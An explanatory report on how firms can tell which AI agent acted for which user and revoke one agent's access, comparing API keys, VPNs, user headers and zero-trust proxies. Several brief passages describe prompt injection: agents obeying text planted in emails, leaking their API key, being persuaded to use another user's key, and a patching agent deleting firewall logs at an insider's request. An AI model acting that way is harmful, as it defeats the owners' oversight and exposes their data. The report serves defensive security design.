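# Static API keys, VPNs and AI agents: attributing actions to a user and an agent, and revoking access

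## Background: users, agents and the credentials they present

Online services and company databases answer requests from programs as well as from people. Before answering, a service checks a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token, that the sender presents. Much of this traffic still relies on two older arrangements, static API keys and virtual private networks (VPNs). A static API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to an application programming interface (API), the set of operations a service offers to other programs. The string stays valid until someone revokes or replaces it. A VPN is an encrypted tunnel that admits a device to a private network. Companies had both long before AI agents, and now also use them to connect agents to mail, customer records and code. A request from an agent can look exactly like one from the person it works for,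 or from another agent. Revoking one agent's access can therefore also cut off several other agents, or the person.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses which tools to call. A tool is any operation the program can perform outside the model, such as querying a database or sending an email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold supplies the tools, memory and other modules. Together, the three parts run a loop of planning, acting and observing, which the paper's definition of an agent requires.

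Suppose an employee asks an agent for a customer's last invoice. The harness sends the model this instruction and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that specifies a tool and the customer's name. The harness then builds a request to the customer database, attaches a credential and sends it. The harness adds the database's response to the model's input and calls the model again for the next step. The database receives only the request and the credential, not the employee's instruction or whatever text led to the tool call.

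People often use "the agent" to mean different things. The model is a set of trained weights, often running on another company's servers. One model can drive thousands of unrelated agents, so the model's name does not identify an agent. The process is the running copy of the harness on a particular machine, and it sends the credential. The operator is the person or organisation that configures the agent and gives it tools. The user is the person whose task the agent is carrying out. The operator and the user may be the same person on a laptop, but on a company server the operator is the company and the user can change from one conversation to the next.

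*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for an identity record that covers the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope (the operations and data that a credential permits) and duration of its authority, and enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later. Current practice falls far short of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital-identity standards body, describes an agent's identity today as often just a client ID, a label for the connecting software that reveals almost nothing about the agent.

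### Credentials, accounts and logs

A principal is a person, agent or program that a system can name and hold permissions for. Authentication establishes which principal sent a request, and authorization determines whether that principal may perform the requested action. An ordinary login authenticates only the user. For an agent, South and colleagues say that the service must authenticate the agent software as well as the user, and that authenticating the user includes capturing their intent to delegate specific permissions.

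Services also keep audit logs, which typically record the time, the operation and the principal. An entry can be no more specific than the information in the request. If the credential belongs to an account called "integration-2", the log will identify the principal only as "integration-2".

That name would suit a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Service accounts often rely on bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Static API keys are bearer credentials, as are many of the tokens that services issue after a login. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shared credential is a key, token or account that several people or agents use, whether by design or because someone copied it.

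Newer credentials carry more information. A workload identity names a running program, and a delegation token names both a user and the agent acting for that user.

### Three questions

Suppose a customer record disappears and the log contains a valid request to delete it. The firm needs to know which agent made the request, for which user, and whether it can revoke that access without revoking anyone else's.

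The first two are questions of attribution, which means establishing from records which agent performed an action and for which user. The third is about selective revocation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three similar questions under traceable identity: "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Authorisation here is about whether the action was permissible when it happened, whereas revocation is about what the agent can do next. The Consensus covers revocation indirectly, since it also expects identifiers and credentials to support intervention when a system malfunctions.

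According to South and colleagues, services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own, so the log identifies the user but doesn't identify the agent. This is impersonation, in which the agent uses the user's identity. Under delegation, the agent acts for the user and the record names both. When a program uses a service account, the log may name the program but not who asked it to act.

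Attributing actions to an agent and revoking its access are also separate capabilities. If a firm issued a separate key to every agent but kept no list of which agent has which, it could revoke any one key without affecting the others, but it wouldn't know which one to revoke. If its agents instead shared one key and added their own names to each request, the log would contain names, though these may be wrong, and revoking the key would cut off every agent.

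*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, gives an example of selective revocation. Someone steals the laptop of an employee called Clara, and the IT department revokes her access token without making anyone else change credentials. This works because the token belongs only to Clara. If she had three agents using that token, revoking it to stop one of them would also stop the other two and Clara.

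### An example firm

An example firm has four employees, Ana, Ben, Mei and Omar, who all use the same online customer-records service. Each works in it by hand and also runs three personal agents on a laptop: one for code, one for mail and calendar, and one for spreadsheets and documents. One shared support agent runs on a company server, and any of the four can ask it to look up or change a record. The firm has 13 agents, 12 of them personal.

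A request has more possible sources than that, because a source here means both who or what made the request and for whom.

| Who or what acts | For whom | Where | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee, by hand | The same employee | Laptop | 4 |
| A personal agent | Its owner | Laptop | 12 |
| The support agent | Any one of the four employees | Server | 4 |
| Total | | | 20 |

Counting by person gives the same total. A request for Ana can come from Ana herself, one of her three agents or the support agent. That makes five possibilities for each of the four employees, or 20 in all. If a log shows only the user, five possibilities remain. Showing only the agent is enough when a personal agent acted, because each has one owner, but the support agent could have acted for any of the four employees. To narrow the 20 possibilities to one every time, the log must record both the user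 and the agent, and reliably show when a person worked without an agent.

Ana may want to revoke her mail agent's access and keep the other two agents. The firm may want to revoke the support agent's access entirely, or only stop it from acting for Omar while it continues to serve the other three users.

The count stays at 20 if we treat any sub-agent as part of the agent that started it and assume that the support agent acts for one user at a time. Real agents in group chats and shared codebases may serve several people with different permissions at once. South and colleagues knew of no popular protocol that supports this.

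NIST describes a common and convenient arrangement in which an agent runs locally under the user's own account. The agent can then impersonate the user and has broad access to whatever the user can reach. If credentials are stored in local files, Ana's code agent could probably read the ones meant for her mail agent, unless something on the laptop isolates the two agents. Giving each agent its own credentials does not keep the agents separate if one can use another's.

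### Attribution and intent

Even a perfect log of an agent's actions doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Suppose the log proves that Ana's mail agent deleted a folder on her behalf at 10:02. She may have asked the agent to tidy her mailbox and not expected it to delete so much, or the agent may have acted on a sentence in a stranger's email.

With conventional software this gap is small. South and colleagues treat a button click or a submitted form as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent must infer what the user wants from free text, a scanned invoice, a voice recording or a forwarded email thread, none of which contains explicit, machine-readable consent.

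The organisation's wishes also count, not just the user's. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario in which a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both, although the organisation did not want the logs deleted. An accurate record of the agent and the user would help find the culprit afterwards, but it would not have shown at the time that the request was improper.

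*How to Count AIs* puts more weight on such records, arguing that cryptographically signed actions leave a permanent, verifiable trail of who authorised what, which investigators can follow back to a human principal. That seems right about authority. If a key permits wire transfers, a valid signature ties a transfer to that key and to whoever delegated it, but does not show that a person chose that transfer. The signature may well be enough for liability, since a firm can hold Ana answerable for her agents without proving that she wanted each action. Investigators would need other evidence to work out whether an agent misread her or an attacker steered it.

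Some proposals try to record intent separately. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two coalitions asked for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution. The draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of both their actions and their intent.

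Google's Agent Payments Protocol, described by South and colleagues, is a more concrete design for purchases. The user's instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate", and the user then signs a "Cart Mandate" to approve a specific purchase. The second signature is good evidence that the user wanted the item. But for tasks the user has authorised in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the stated conditions, and then the only evidence of intent is the original instruction.

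When users have to approve every step, they learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving, so each click is weaker evidence that they meant to allow that step. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals flood a victim with login prompts until the victim approves one.

### Why agents make an old problem harder

Programs have shared accounts for as long as service accounts have existed. In NIST's view, agent deployments mostly repeat decades-old mistakes in identity systems. But agents do make those mistakes worse.

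*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a conventional service account as running a stable program against predefined resources. An administrator can therefore list the permissions in advance, and an investigator can often recognise the program by its pattern of activity, even under a shared account. A backup job, for example, might read the same tables at two every morning. An agent, however, chooses its operations at run time. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, notes that the same prompt may produce materially different actions on successive runs, and concludes that behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity. An investigator probably can't recognise an agent by its behaviour, then, if the credential doesn't identify it.

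Permissions are also hard to set for an agent that chooses its actions at run time. The security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can do that when the required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. It is easier to grant too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needed only those of the person asking.

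In one scenario from South and colleagues, a marketing analyst tells an agent in one sentence to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of API calls within seconds. An agent working that fast can do a lot of damage between someone's decision to revoke its access and the moment the service stops accepting its requests.

Agents can also take instructions from the data they read, so an attacker may be able to direct one by planting text in an email or a web page. This is called prompt injection. The Directorate describes a related danger in which an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent sent the requests. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a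 trusted program that an outsider induces to misuse its authority. An ordinary service account can be exploited in the same way, but the program behind it doesn't usually treat text in an incoming email as a possible instruction.

Agents can also start other agents. Ana's code agent might start one sub-agent to run tests and another to write documentation. If it passes its own credential to both, the service receives requests from three processes under one identity, and stopping the code agent may not stop the sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such workers are short-lived while the effects of their actions last. The process that deleted a record may have exited before anyone opens the log. An agent may also outlive the session in which a user authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says organisations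 should decide whether the agent's credentials in that case expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation.

There is some disagreement about how much of this needs new mechanisms. NIST regards existing identity standards as the foundation to build on. South and colleagues partly agree. They think current frameworks work well when one organisation controls the whole environment and the agent works while the user is present, but much less well when agents cross organisational boundaries, work unattended or serve several people at once. By these criteria, the example firm has a fairly easy case because it controls its own laptops and server. The support agent is harder to handle because it acts for four people who may not all have the same permissions.

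## What an API key tells the service that receives it

Suppose Ana asks her mail agent to correct a phone number in the firm's customer-records service. The agent's harness writes a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most APIs use. The request contains the address of the customer record, the new number and several headers, which are labelled lines of text about the request. One header holds the API key. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Restricting API access with API keys* puts the key in a header named "x-api-key". Many other services read it from one named "Authorization".

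### From the header to the log

The service looks for the string in a table of the keys it has issued. Some services store only a hash of each key and compare hashes instead. A hash is a fixed-length string that is easy to compute from the key but practically impossible to reverse. If the service finds a match, it reads the account and permissions listed for that key. It then checks that the key is still active and that the permissions cover the change, updates the phone number and adds a line to its log.

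That match is the only authentication. The service doesn't examine the program that sent the string. If her code agent sent the same request with the same key, the service would find the same account and write the same line, except for the time.

The account represents different things in different services. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, a key identifies the calling project, meaning the application or site making the call, not the person using it. The project's owner can restrict a key to a range of IP addresses (the numbers that locate machines on a network) or to a particular mobile app. Other services attach a key to a person's account or to a service account.

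### What an audit record can establish

GitHub is a service that stores and manages software code. Its closest equivalent to an API key is the personal access token, a string that a program sends in the "Authorization" header. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists over twenty audit record fields for one kind of event, a change to an account's billing plan. The table covers the fields that help most with attribution.

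| Field | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| action, @timestamp | Which operation took place, and when | Who wanted it |
| actor, actor_id | Which account GitHub holds responsible | Whether the account's owner, an agent or a thief sent the request |
| token_id, hashed_token | Which token the sender used | Which program was using the token |
| programmatic_access_type | What type of credential it was | Whether the program was an agent or an ordinary script |
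| token_scopes | Which permissions the token had | Whether the task needed them |
| user_agent | What the sending software called itself | Whether that was true |
| request_id | Which request this was | Where it came from, unless the sender kept a matching record |

The hashed token is probably the most useful field after an incident. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how an investigator can hash a compromised token and search for every event that used it. The search returns a history of one agent's actions if only that agent ever held the token, but if Ana and three agents all used it, their actions are mixed together in one list.

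If the harness logs the ID of every request it sends, an investigator could use the request ID in GitHub's entry to identify the agent. The firm would then depend on a log on Ana's laptop, which an agent with access to her files might be able to change.

Some logs also roughly separate people from programs. GitHub adds token details when an action happens outside its website. OpenAI's *Audit Logs*, which documents the log that the company provides to business customers, lists the actor as either a "session", meaning a login, or an "api_key". For a session, the record can give the user's email address and IP address. For a key, it can give a tracking ID and either the user or the service account that the key belongs to, but the documentation lists no IP address. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes the log as a record of administrative activity, such as creating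 keys and changing settings, so it wouldn't cover most of what an agent does with a model.

If Ana's agent uses a key that belongs to her user account, her email address will appear in the entry. OpenAI describes that field as the user who performed the action, but the entry shows only that someone or something performed it with Ana's key.

The documentation for Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), contains the same slip. *CloudTrail log file examples* shows a record with the user name "Mateo" and an access key ID, and states that Mateo started two virtual machines. But *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, which defines the fields, explains that this type of record means only that the request came with that user's credentials. If Mateo had given his key to an agent, the record could look exactly the same.

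Unlike an ordinary API key, an AWS access key has a secret part that the program uses to sign each request. The program sends the signature and the key's ID but not the secret, so someone who intercepts a request doesn't obtain the secret. Anyone who copies the secret from a configuration file can still sign requests as Mateo.

### Four separate faults

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, objecting that a key works for anyone who holds it, conveys no identity, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. The document is a draft of best practices by engineers from six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and the identity vendors Okta and Ping Identity. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced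 it with a new version.

An API key contains no verifiable statement about its sender, but the service can look up the account, and the firm may know which agent it gave the key to. How much a key can tell them about the sender depends a good deal on how the firm hands out keys.

Four faults in an API key matter for agents: the key may be shared, long-lived, usable by anyone who holds it, or broad in scope. A key can have any of these faults without the others.

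Sharing an API key harms attribution most directly, because a log entry could have come from any agent that uses the key. It also makes it impossible to revoke the key for one agent without revoking it for all of them, and it tends to widen permissions, since the key must allow whatever any of its users needs.

A key's long life mainly makes revocation harder, because someone has to notice that the key was stolen and revoke it. Short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices the theft, but they don't help identify who used them. If all 13 of the firm's agents shared a token that expired every hour, the firm still couldn't tell from the log which one had acted.

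Any person or program that has an API key can use it, so attribution is uncertain even when the firm issues each key to a single agent. The service's log identifies the key, and the firm infers the agent from its own record of which agent received which key. The firm cannot rely on this inference if another program has a copy. Copies matter less for revocation, because revoking the key at the service disables all of them at once. Deleting the key from one agent's settings leaves the other copies working.

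Overly broad scope is an authorization fault. A key's scope determines how much damage an agent can do, but not whether anyone can identify the agent afterwards. A firm could know for certain that Ana's mail agent deleted the customer database, even though the agent's key should have been read-only.

Treating the faults as one leads to claims that are too strong. An explainer in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, argues that if an agent processes expense reports with static keys, the logs would not show which user's expense caused a call or which function the agent invoked. It is right about the user if the agent is shared, but the claim about the function doesn't follow, because a log can record the operation whatever credential the sender used, as GitHub's does. The explainer also describes static credentials as all-or-nothing, although OpenAI lets customers give each key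 a list of permitted scopes.

Different problems with API keys need different remedies. Giving each user or program a separate key prevents sharing, expiry dates limit how long a key works, and narrow permissions limit what it can do. To deal with copying, the service needs some proof that the sender is the program to which the firm issued the credential, and an ordinary API key can't provide it.

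### Counting the possible sources

To work out how much a key narrows down the example firm's 20 possible sources, we assume that employees also use keys when working by hand, perhaps through a desktop program that stores one, and that nobody has copied a key without permission.

| How the firm issues keys | Key in the log | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| One key for everyone | The shared key | 20 |
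| One key per employee, also used by that employee's agents, and one for the support agent | Ana's key | 4 |
| | The support agent's key | 4 |
| One key per agent, and one per employee for work by hand | The mail agent's key | 1 |
| | Ana's own key | 1 |
| | The support agent's key | 4 |

With a single key, the log doesn't show who made a request or for whom. With one key per employee, the firm knows that a request under Ana's key was for Ana, but it could have come from her or any of her three agents. If each agent has its own key, only the support agent's entries remain ambiguous.

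The number of possible sources falls slightly if employees log in through a website and the log separates logins from keys. Entries made with keys then no longer include work done by hand, so a shared key leaves 16 possible sources and Ana's key leaves three. This holds only if agents don't use the employees' browsers. An agent that operates Ana's browser while she is logged in will appear in the log as an ordinary session.

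How the firm assigns keys also determines whom a revocation affects. The firm can stop Ana's mail agent alone only if each agent has its own key. Even then, revoking the support agent's single key would stop it from acting for Ana, Ben and Mei as well as Omar.

### The case for one key per agent

These figures support a fairly good defence of API keys. The firm could give each agent its own key, limit each key to the operations the agent needs, and keep a list of which agent has which key. It could then attribute the actions of 12 of its 13 agents, and revoke any one agent's access without affecting the others. It wouldn't need a new protocol, and most of the extra work would be creating keys and maintaining the list.

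Google Cloud advises API providers that need to tell callers apart to create a separate project and key for each caller that doesn't have its own project, and to choose project names that make the caller easy to identify. It also says that keys are useful for blocking anonymous traffic, limiting the number of calls, finding patterns of use and filtering logs. An administrator could use the last two to notice that one agent had suddenly started reading thousands of customer records.

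The firm's list matters because the service may not help much if someone loses track of a key. Google's documentation warns that its service-management system has no method for looking up a project directly from a key. If an administrator finds a key in an old configuration file and nobody recorded where it came from, finding out what will break when they revoke it may take some work.

Google recommends API keys for some purposes, but says they cannot identify individual users or provide secure authorization. The proposal therefore has to work without either, and it has problems in three situations.

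#### Copied keys

If Ana's three agents can read one another's key files, a request made with any of their keys could have come from Ana or any of the three agents, just as when they all shared her key. It could also have come from a thief with a copy of the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the service also can't tell the intended agent from a compromised version of it.

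Restricting a key to certain IP addresses helps stop a thief on another network from using it, but it won't distinguish between three agents on one laptop, which normally share an address. To stop the agents from using each other's keys, Ana would have to run each one under a separate operating-system account or in another isolated environment, and store its key where the others can't read it.

Agents also give attackers a new way to obtain a key. Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025) describes a prompt injection that makes the agent send its key to an outside address. Auth0 sells a system that stores credentials for agents, so it has an interest in making keys look dangerous, but the attack is plausible whenever the model can see the key or read the file that contains it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues prohibits the model from ever having access to the agent's credentials. Developers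 can comply by having the harness attach the key after the model has chosen a tool, but an agent that can read any file on the laptop may still find the key.

#### Agents that serve several users

Separate keys help least with the support agent. Its single key doesn't identify the user, and it must allow everything that any of the four employees may ask for. If Mei is allowed to see payment details and Omar isn't, the key still has to cover payment details. When Omar asks for them, the service checks the key's permissions and returns the data. Only the support agent's own software can refuse him, and if that software leaves the decision to the model, Omar may be able to persuade the model to allow the request.

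The firm could instead give the support agent four keys, one for each employee. Each request made with a given key could then have come from only one source. The service could limit Omar's key to what Omar may see, and the firm could revoke that key without affecting the other three employees. The firm would have 20 keys in total, one for each possible source.

But the support agent would hold all four of its keys and choose between them. If it confused two conversations, or an attacker persuaded it to use Mei's key for Omar's request, the service could not detect this. A company with 400 employees and ten shared agents would also need 4,000 keys to cover every pair, and someone would have to create, protect and replace them. This might be a reasonable stopgap for the four-person firm, but the larger company would in effect be building an identity system out of keys while still relying on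 the agent to identify its user.

#### Services with account-wide keys

The third difficulty is how much access services give each key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes static keys as coarsely scoped, typically covering an endpoint (one address in an API) or a whole account. Auth0 claims that most keys have broad permissions, but gives no figures. OpenAI's scoped keys are an exception to both descriptions.

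Some services might let a customer create many keys but give each one full access to the account. The firm could then still tell its personal agents apart and revoke their keys separately, but the mail agent would be able to delete records that it only needs to read. If the service allows only one key per account, the firm also loses separate attribution and revocation. It could open an account for each agent, but this may cost more and may not be possible when all the agents need the same customer records. It could also route the agents' calls through its own program, which would hold the key and log each agent's calls, although all the calls would still reach the service as if from one caller.

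So the defence is strong for an agent that serves one person, keeps its key away from other programs and uses a service with scoped keys. All 12 personal agents at the example firm meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on how employees have set up their laptops.

### A user name in a header

The support agent could name the user in a second header, perhaps called "X-User", sent with its API key. When Omar asks the agent for a customer's address, the header would contain "Omar", and the service could log both the agent's name and his.

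The support agent writes that header itself, and the API key doesn't verify the rest of the request. The service will accept the key whether the header contains "Ana" or the name of someone who doesn't exist. The "user_agent" field in GitHub's records has the same weakness, because the sending software normally supplies its own description.

AWS offers a header of this kind, "X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id", in which a program that calls an AWS-hosted agent can name the user. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* explains that AWS treats the name as an opaque identifier and relies on the calling program to supply the right one, without checking it against a logged-in user. AWS does authenticate the calling program, but this establishes only which program named the user.

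The hosted agent uses the name in this header to obtain tokens for outside services on that user's behalf. If Omar can change the value to "Mei", he can make the log wrong and may also get the agent to work with Mei's files. AWS warns about this kind of impersonation and tells customers to take the name from the user's authenticated login instead of accepting whatever the client sends.

A calling program needs a separate permission to use the header. AWS also recommends that customers give that permission only to programs they trust, deny it where nobody needs the feature, and log which authenticated program supplied which user name. AWS intends the header for companies that manage their own user identifiers and for developers who want a quick test. For production systems with a login provider, it recommends a signed token that AWS can verify.

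With these precautions, a header can still be useful evidence. Suppose the support agent's server requires Omar to log in, and ordinary code on that server, not the model, copies his name from the login into the header. No other program has the server's key. The firm can then be reasonably confident that a request marked "Omar" came from Omar, because it controls the server and can inspect the code. If the model instead fills in the name as part of a tool call, a sentence in a customer's email might change it.

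Unlike the firm, an outside service can't inspect the server. If the firm wants to stop Omar from using the support agent, the service could agree to reject every request marked "Omar", but that would stop him only as long as the agent kept labeling his requests correctly.

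## What a VPN shows about who is acting

A service also sees the network address that a request comes from. The support agent can put any name in an "X-User" header, but it can't easily fake its address, because the service sends its reply there. If Ana's laptop connects through the firm's VPN, the laptop may have received its address only after she logged in, so the firm might hope to use the address to identify her.

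### From the login to the forwarded packet

NIST's *Guide to IPsec VPNs* describes the usual arrangement for remote workers. The firm runs a gateway at the edge of its private network, and each laptop runs VPN software that connects to the gateway using IPsec, a common set of standards for encrypting network traffic.

When Ana connects, her laptop and the gateway set up a secret encryption key and then prove their identities to each other. Her laptop may do this by signing part of the exchange with a private key, and the gateway then checks the signature against a certificate the firm issued. Some organisations instead give everyone the same secret string, called a pre-shared key. NIST considers this less secure, because anyone who knows the string can impersonate anyone else in the group. With a pre-shared key and no other login, the gateway couldn't reliably tell the four employees apart,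 let alone their agents.

The laptop then receives a virtual address from the firm's range. It puts this address on each packet (a block of data with a source and a destination), encrypts the packet and wraps it in a second one. The outer packet travels across the internet from the laptop's real address to the gateway. The gateway unwraps and decrypts the inner packet, checks it against its traffic rules and forwards it. The firm's internal network treats the packet as if it came from inside.

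Ana logs in to the VPN once, and that login covers whatever her laptop sends through the tunnel afterwards. Her mail agent therefore never has to handle a VPN credential. When the agent opens a connection, the operating system normally sends it through the same tunnel, from the same virtual address, as a connection from her browser.

On some networks, an agent needs only a VPN connection. NIST gives the example of a federal agency whose internal web services accept requests from anyone who can reach them. On such a network, Ana's agents could read records without an API key, and the services could log only a network address, not an account.

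### What the gateway and the service can log

The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security requirements for military networks. Its *Virtual Private Network (VPN) Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires a gateway to log what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, and which person or process it involved. A gateway can record which process was involved only if the process identifies itself, and an agent that uses a tunnel Ana has already opened doesn't identify itself to the gateway.

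| Question | VPN gateway's log | Service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who logged in to the VPN? | The user account or certificate | Nothing |
| Where did the traffic come from? | The laptop's real and virtual addresses | The virtual address, or a substitute for it |
| What did the sender ask for? | Usually only the destination's address and port | The operation and the record |
| Which API key did the sender use? | Usually nothing | The key or its account |
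| Which program sent the request? | Nothing | At most, what the program calls itself |

Ana's VPN login and the deletion of a customer record therefore appear in different logs, and neither log reliably identifies the agent.

### Reading a record and deleting it

A gateway can block traffic as well as forward it. Its rules typically refer to addresses, protocols and ports (numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a server). In NIST's examples, one rule allows connections to a web server but blocks file sharing, and another confines remote developers to the development network.

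No such rule can let Ana's agent read a customer record but not delete it. In a typical web API, a request to read a record begins with GET and a request to delete it begins with DELETE. Both go to the same server, usually on port 443, so every field the rule checks is the same. The requests differ only in their contents, which the agent's harness normally encrypts with TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. The gateway removes the VPN's encryption but not the TLS encryption.

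The firm could install a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on, and let it decrypt the requests and look for the word DELETE. But some APIs use the same web address and request type for every operation and name the operation in the request body, so the proxy would also have to parse each API's format.

### Counting sources by address

To see how much an address narrows down the example firm's 20 possible sources, assume that everyone shares one API key, all four employees connect through the VPN, and each uses only their own laptop.

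If the customer-records service has a private link to the firm's network, it can see each laptop's virtual address. A request from Ana's address could have come from Ana or any of her three agents.

An ordinary online service gets less information. Private addresses don't work on the public internet, so a gateway or router replaces them with a public one through network address translation. NIST describes a common form that maps many private addresses to a single public address and uses port numbers to tell the connections apart. All four laptops then reach the service from one address, so there are 16 possible sources.

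The support agent runs on the firm's server, so it might never use an employee's tunnel. If the server has its own public address, the service can identify the agent but not which of the four employees it is acting for. If the server and the laptops share an address, all 20 possibilities remain.

| Address in the service's log | Possible sources |
|---|---|
| Ana's laptop | 4 |
| One address for all laptops | 16 |
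| The support agent's server | 4 |
| One address for the laptops and the server | 20 |

At best, VPN addresses narrow down the source of a request made with a shared key as far as a separate key for each employee would. If Ana already has her own key, her laptop's address doesn't narrow the source further, because her key and her laptop leave the same four possible sources. The address can help reveal a copied key, though. If a request arrives with Ana's key from Ben's laptop, either she borrowed his laptop or something on it has her key.

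### Joining the two logs

Suppose the service's log shows that someone deleted a record at 10:02 from the address 10.8.0.12. The gateway's log shows that Ana's laptop had that address from 9:14 until 12:30. An investigator can match the address and time to tell that the request came through Ana's tunnel, even if the whole firm shares the API key.

This works only if the gateway records which laptop had which address and the two clocks agree. Gateways can reuse addresses from a pool. If Ana had disconnected at 10:00 and Ben had received her old address at 10:01, a two-minute clock error could lead the firm to blame the wrong person.

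With address translation, the investigator also needs a record of which port number was assigned to which laptop's connection at that moment, and the service must have logged the port. Some logs, such as OpenAI's entries for API keys, may not include an IP address.

With split tunnelling, the laptop sends only traffic for the firm's own network through the VPN and everything else straight to the internet. A request to an online service then arrives from Ana's home IP address, and the gateway's log has no entry for it. NIST strongly discourages split tunnelling, though it acknowledges that some organisations prefer it to save bandwidth, or have legal reasons for not handling unrelated traffic.

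Even with a perfect match, the investigator can trace the connection only to the laptop. To tell whether Ana or one of her three agents was acting, the investigator would need a record from the laptop of which program opened the connection.

### What disabling a VPN account cuts off

Suppose Ana's mail agent is deleting records and an administrator disables her VPN account. Ana and all three of her agents then lose access to everything they can reach only through the VPN, although the firm wanted to stop only the mail agent.

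Revoking VPN access may not take effect immediately. In NIST's example, the agency can easily revoke a developer's certificate when the developer leaves, but an open tunnel lasts until one end closes it or it has been inactive for a certain time. An agent that keeps sending requests could keep the tunnel from becoming inactive. The administrator should therefore end the open session as well as disable the account.

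Disabling the account also fails to stop agents that don't use the tunnel. The support agent can still act for Ana from the server. If she had moved her code agent to a cloud provider and given it an API key for the customer-records service, that agent would keep working too. Even the mail agent might continue, because if the service accepts requests from any address, the agent can send them over Ana's home internet connection with the same key. To prevent this, the firm must either revoke the key at the service or restrict it in advance to the firm's own addresses.

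DISA requires gateways to limit each user account to one open session at a time, or to a number the organisation chooses. This is meant to reduce the risk of denial-of-service attacks, but a limit of one would also prevent an agent on another machine from using Ana's VPN account while she is connected. It would not affect agents that share her laptop's session.

### A key for every machine

Most of these problems come from giving one tunnel to a laptop that runs several agents. NIST describes an alternative called mesh encryption, in which every machine has its own credentials and sets up an encrypted connection directly with each machine it contacts, without a central gateway.

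The firm could run each of Ana's agents in its own virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), each with its own key and address. Her mail agent's address would then have one possible source instead of four, and the firm could remove that machine from the network without disturbing Ana or her other agents. For personal agents, this is about as good as giving each its own API key.

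The network key still identifies a machine, not a program, so anything else running on the mail agent's machine would appear under the same address. The support agent's machine would still serve four users, and its key would not show which of them the agent was acting for. Attribution also depends on who creates the keys. In one design NIST describes, a central controller sets up the encryption and gives the machines their keys. Anyone who takes over that controller can pose as the machines it manages, so NIST prefers designs in which the machines negotiate their own keys.

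It is somewhat easier to tell which program sent the traffic on phones, which usually isolate apps from one another. NIST notes that an organisation can set up the VPN so that only its own app may use the tunnel. Use of the tunnel would then give some evidence of which program sent the traffic, though one app might still run several agents.

### Checking identity instead of location

Google went further and stopped relying on a private network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explained that an attacker who breaches a company's perimeter has relatively easy access to everything inside it, and announced that Google was moving its internal applications to the internet. According to Google, the project, also called BeyondCorp, began as an effort to let every employee work from untrusted networks without a VPN.

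The general approach is known as zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a US government guide also known as SP 800-207, holds that network location alone should earn no trust. A request from inside the office has to meet the same security requirements as one from a café. The guide compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted. Under zero trust, the system grants or refuses access to a combination of user, application and device. For agents, this is an improvement on a VPN login because the decision takes the program into account.

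#### Google's access proxy

*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes the proxy that applies this approach at Google and handles employees' requests to internal web services. A laptop proves its identity with a certificate and a matching private key, which is very hard to copy if the laptop keeps it in a security chip. The user logs in separately. The proxy checks both identities against the company's access rules, records the user and the device with details of the request, and passes the request on.

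The proxy removes the user's credential first, so that the service behind it can't reuse the credential. The proxy can also add headers with facts about the sender. These resemble the "X-User" header but are much more trustworthy, because the proxy and the service authenticate each other and no other program can supply the headers.

If the example firm had such a proxy, one log entry would connect Ana, her laptop and the request, so nobody would need to match addresses and times. But the request could still have come from any of the four possible sources. Google set up its laptops so that browsers, command-line tools and background programs could all use the device's key. If an agent also had access to Ana's login, the proxy could not distinguish its requests from those Ana made herself on her laptop.

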